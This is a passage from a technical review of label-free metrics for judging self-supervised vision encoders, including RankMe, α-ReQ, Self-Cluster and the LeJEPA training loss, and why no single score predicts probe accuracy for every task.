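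RankMe predicts probe accuracy poorly across methods. Its correlations are much higher within one architecture, where they reach 0.94 and are significant in 23 of 24 cases. But most of those models are supervised, and much of the effect probably comes from width, since a wider network can have a higher rank. Dividing the rank by the number of dimensions changes the correlation from 0.90 to −0.54 for the RegNet family on CIFAR-100.

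Self-Cluster did much better among self-supervised models. This fits Wang and Isola's findings, because Self-Cluster is another measure of uniformity. For unit vectors, it is a rescaled version of the second term of the spectral contrastive loss. Self-Cluster did not predict accuracy for supervised models, or for any type of model on satellite images. With only 32 self-supervised models, the exact correlations are also uncertain.

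α-ReQ was unstable because the exponent depends on which part of the curve one fits. Its correlation with accuracy was insignificant on most datasets. Among models with an exponent below 1, accuracy on three datasets tended to fall as the exponent approached 1, the opposite of what the proposal predicts.

Effective rank has the same weakness on medical images. *Manekko* (2026) compared encoders for 3D scans and found that the one with the highest normalised rank, 0.83, was worse than three others at segmentation (marking structures in a scan). *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) also reports that the order of effective ranks didn't match the order of diagnostic performance.

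### The training loss of LeJEPA

A training loss costs nothing extra to compute. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, argue that theirs is informative enough to replace labels when choosing hyperparameters. It is

$$L_{\text{LeJEPA}}=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{SIGReg}}$$

where $\lambda$ is now a weight, not an eigenvalue. The first part is a form of alignment loss for several views, which measures how far each view's output lies from the average output of the image's large crops. The second part, SIGReg, prevents collapse. It projects the outputs onto random lines and penalises any departure from a standard normal distribution on each line.

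Balestriero and LeCun varied the learning rate, weight decay, number of epochs and $\lambda$. Lower final loss went with higher linear-probe accuracy, and the Spearman correlation between the two had a magnitude of about 0.85. They report that this holds for several datasets and architectures.

Part of the remaining mismatch comes from $\lambda$. The same encoder, with a prediction loss of 0.1 and a SIGReg value of 1, has a total loss of 0.118 for $\lambda=0.02$ and 0.19 for $\lambda=0.1$. Dividing the loss by about $\lambda^{0.4}$ raised the correlation to nearly 0.99. But Balestriero and LeCun found this exponent by comparing losses with measured accuracies, so the choice used labels. That correlation is therefore less impressive than it would be on new data with the exponent fixed in advance.

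These results concern different settings of one method. They don't imply that a LeJEPA encoder is better than a SimCLR encoder with a higher loss, since the two losses measure different things. Changing the augmentation would raise the same problem as it does for InfoNCE.

The two parts of the loss can also be more informative separately than combined. In *LeAVJEPA* (2026), which applies the method to video with sound, accuracy was about 65–70% for $\lambda=0.03$ and $\lambda=0.05$ but only 13% for $\lambda=0.1$. The standard deviation of the outputs was similar in all three cases, so a check for collapse would not have detected the failure. It was visible in the alignment part, which levelled off at about 0.33 instead of falling towards 0.1. *$\lambda$-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a milder case on ImageNet-100, where applying SIGReg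 to the encoder's output as well made positive pairs less similar and reduced linear-probe accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

### Checkpoints from a single run

*VISReg* (2026) introduces a related method and reports a Pearson correlation of −0.996 between loss and probe accuracy during 100 epochs of training on ImageNet. *PEIRA* (Arbel, Terver and Ponce, 2026) also reports a strong correlation between its training objective and accuracy. However, a high correlation within one run is weak evidence that loss predicts accuracy. In a successful run, the loss falls and accuracy rises, so the two correlate strongly even if the loss contains no information about when accuracy stops improving. The number of epochs left would also correlate with accuracy, because it falls during training too.

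A better test needs a run in which the encoder gets worse. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small LeJEPA encoders on simulated images generated from three known factors, two for shape and one for energy. At each checkpoint, a linear readout predicted the factors from the frozen representation. The average $R^2$, the fraction of a factor's variance that the readout explains, measured how readable the factors were.

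In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose and then fell abruptly, while the loss kept falling and RankMe kept rising overall. In every run with a decline, the checkpoints with the lowest loss and the highest RankMe came at or after its start. The checkpoint selected by LiDAR did too in all but one. Each choice gave an $R^2$ a median of 0.21 below that of the best checkpoint, no better than taking the last one. Selecting by α-ReQ tended to give early checkpoints, whose readability was close to the best in these runs but fell short of it in runs without a decline.

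The drop also appeared with nonlinear readouts, although the information may survive in a form none of them could recover. The experiment shows that these measures can miss a large drop in readability, but not that they often do. Kakati used one image generator and a simplified form of LeJEPA with two views. With the recommended weight for SIGReg, only three of ten runs declined. None declined when the two views had slightly different shapes instead of identical ones. A SimCLR model learned nothing on these images, so it is unclear whether contrastive training has the same problem.

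### Why no single number works for every label

Even a label-free score that perfectly predicted probe accuracy on object classes wouldn't do so for all labels. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) compared LeJEPA encoders with a randomly initialised one. For every positive weight tested, the trained encoder classified better, averaging about 60–61% accuracy against 54%. The same encoders were worse than the random one at forecasting on all five datasets. A score computed from the encoders alone gives the same ranking for both tasks, so the ranking must be wrong for one of them.

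The two-bit example shows that this problem affects any label-free measure. Suppose one encoder outputs the class bit $A$ and another outputs the background bit $B$. The first is better for recognising cats and the second is better for classifying backgrounds, so whichever encoder the measure ranks higher, the ranking is wrong for one of the two tasks.

Averaging over labels doesn't help either. If the three possible labels are $A$, $B$ and $AB$, a whitened one-number representation $aA+bB+cAB$ captures fractions $a^2$, $b^2$ and $c^2$ of their respective variances. These fractions always add up to 1, so every such encoder is equally good on average. The same holds in more dimensions if we average over a complete set of uncorrelated balanced labels.

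Balestriero and LeCun prove that an even spread is best in one sense. If two representations have the same linear span but one has uneven variances, a least-squares probe with a penalty on its weights has a larger bias on the uneven one for at least one task. But both representations contain the same linearly readable information, so we can't use this result to decide whether an encoder should keep $A$ or $B$.

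Label-free measures can therefore succeed only for a limited family of labels, such as the object classes in most of these tests. GARC depends on the augmentation, and choosing an augmentation involves guessing which image changes leave the label the same. Strong colour changes may give the same high GARC whether the task is to recognise a bird's species or the colour of its feathers, but they probably improve accuracy on the first task and reduce it on the second. Luthra and colleagues' captured posterior energy can distinguish these tasks, but calculating it requires labels.
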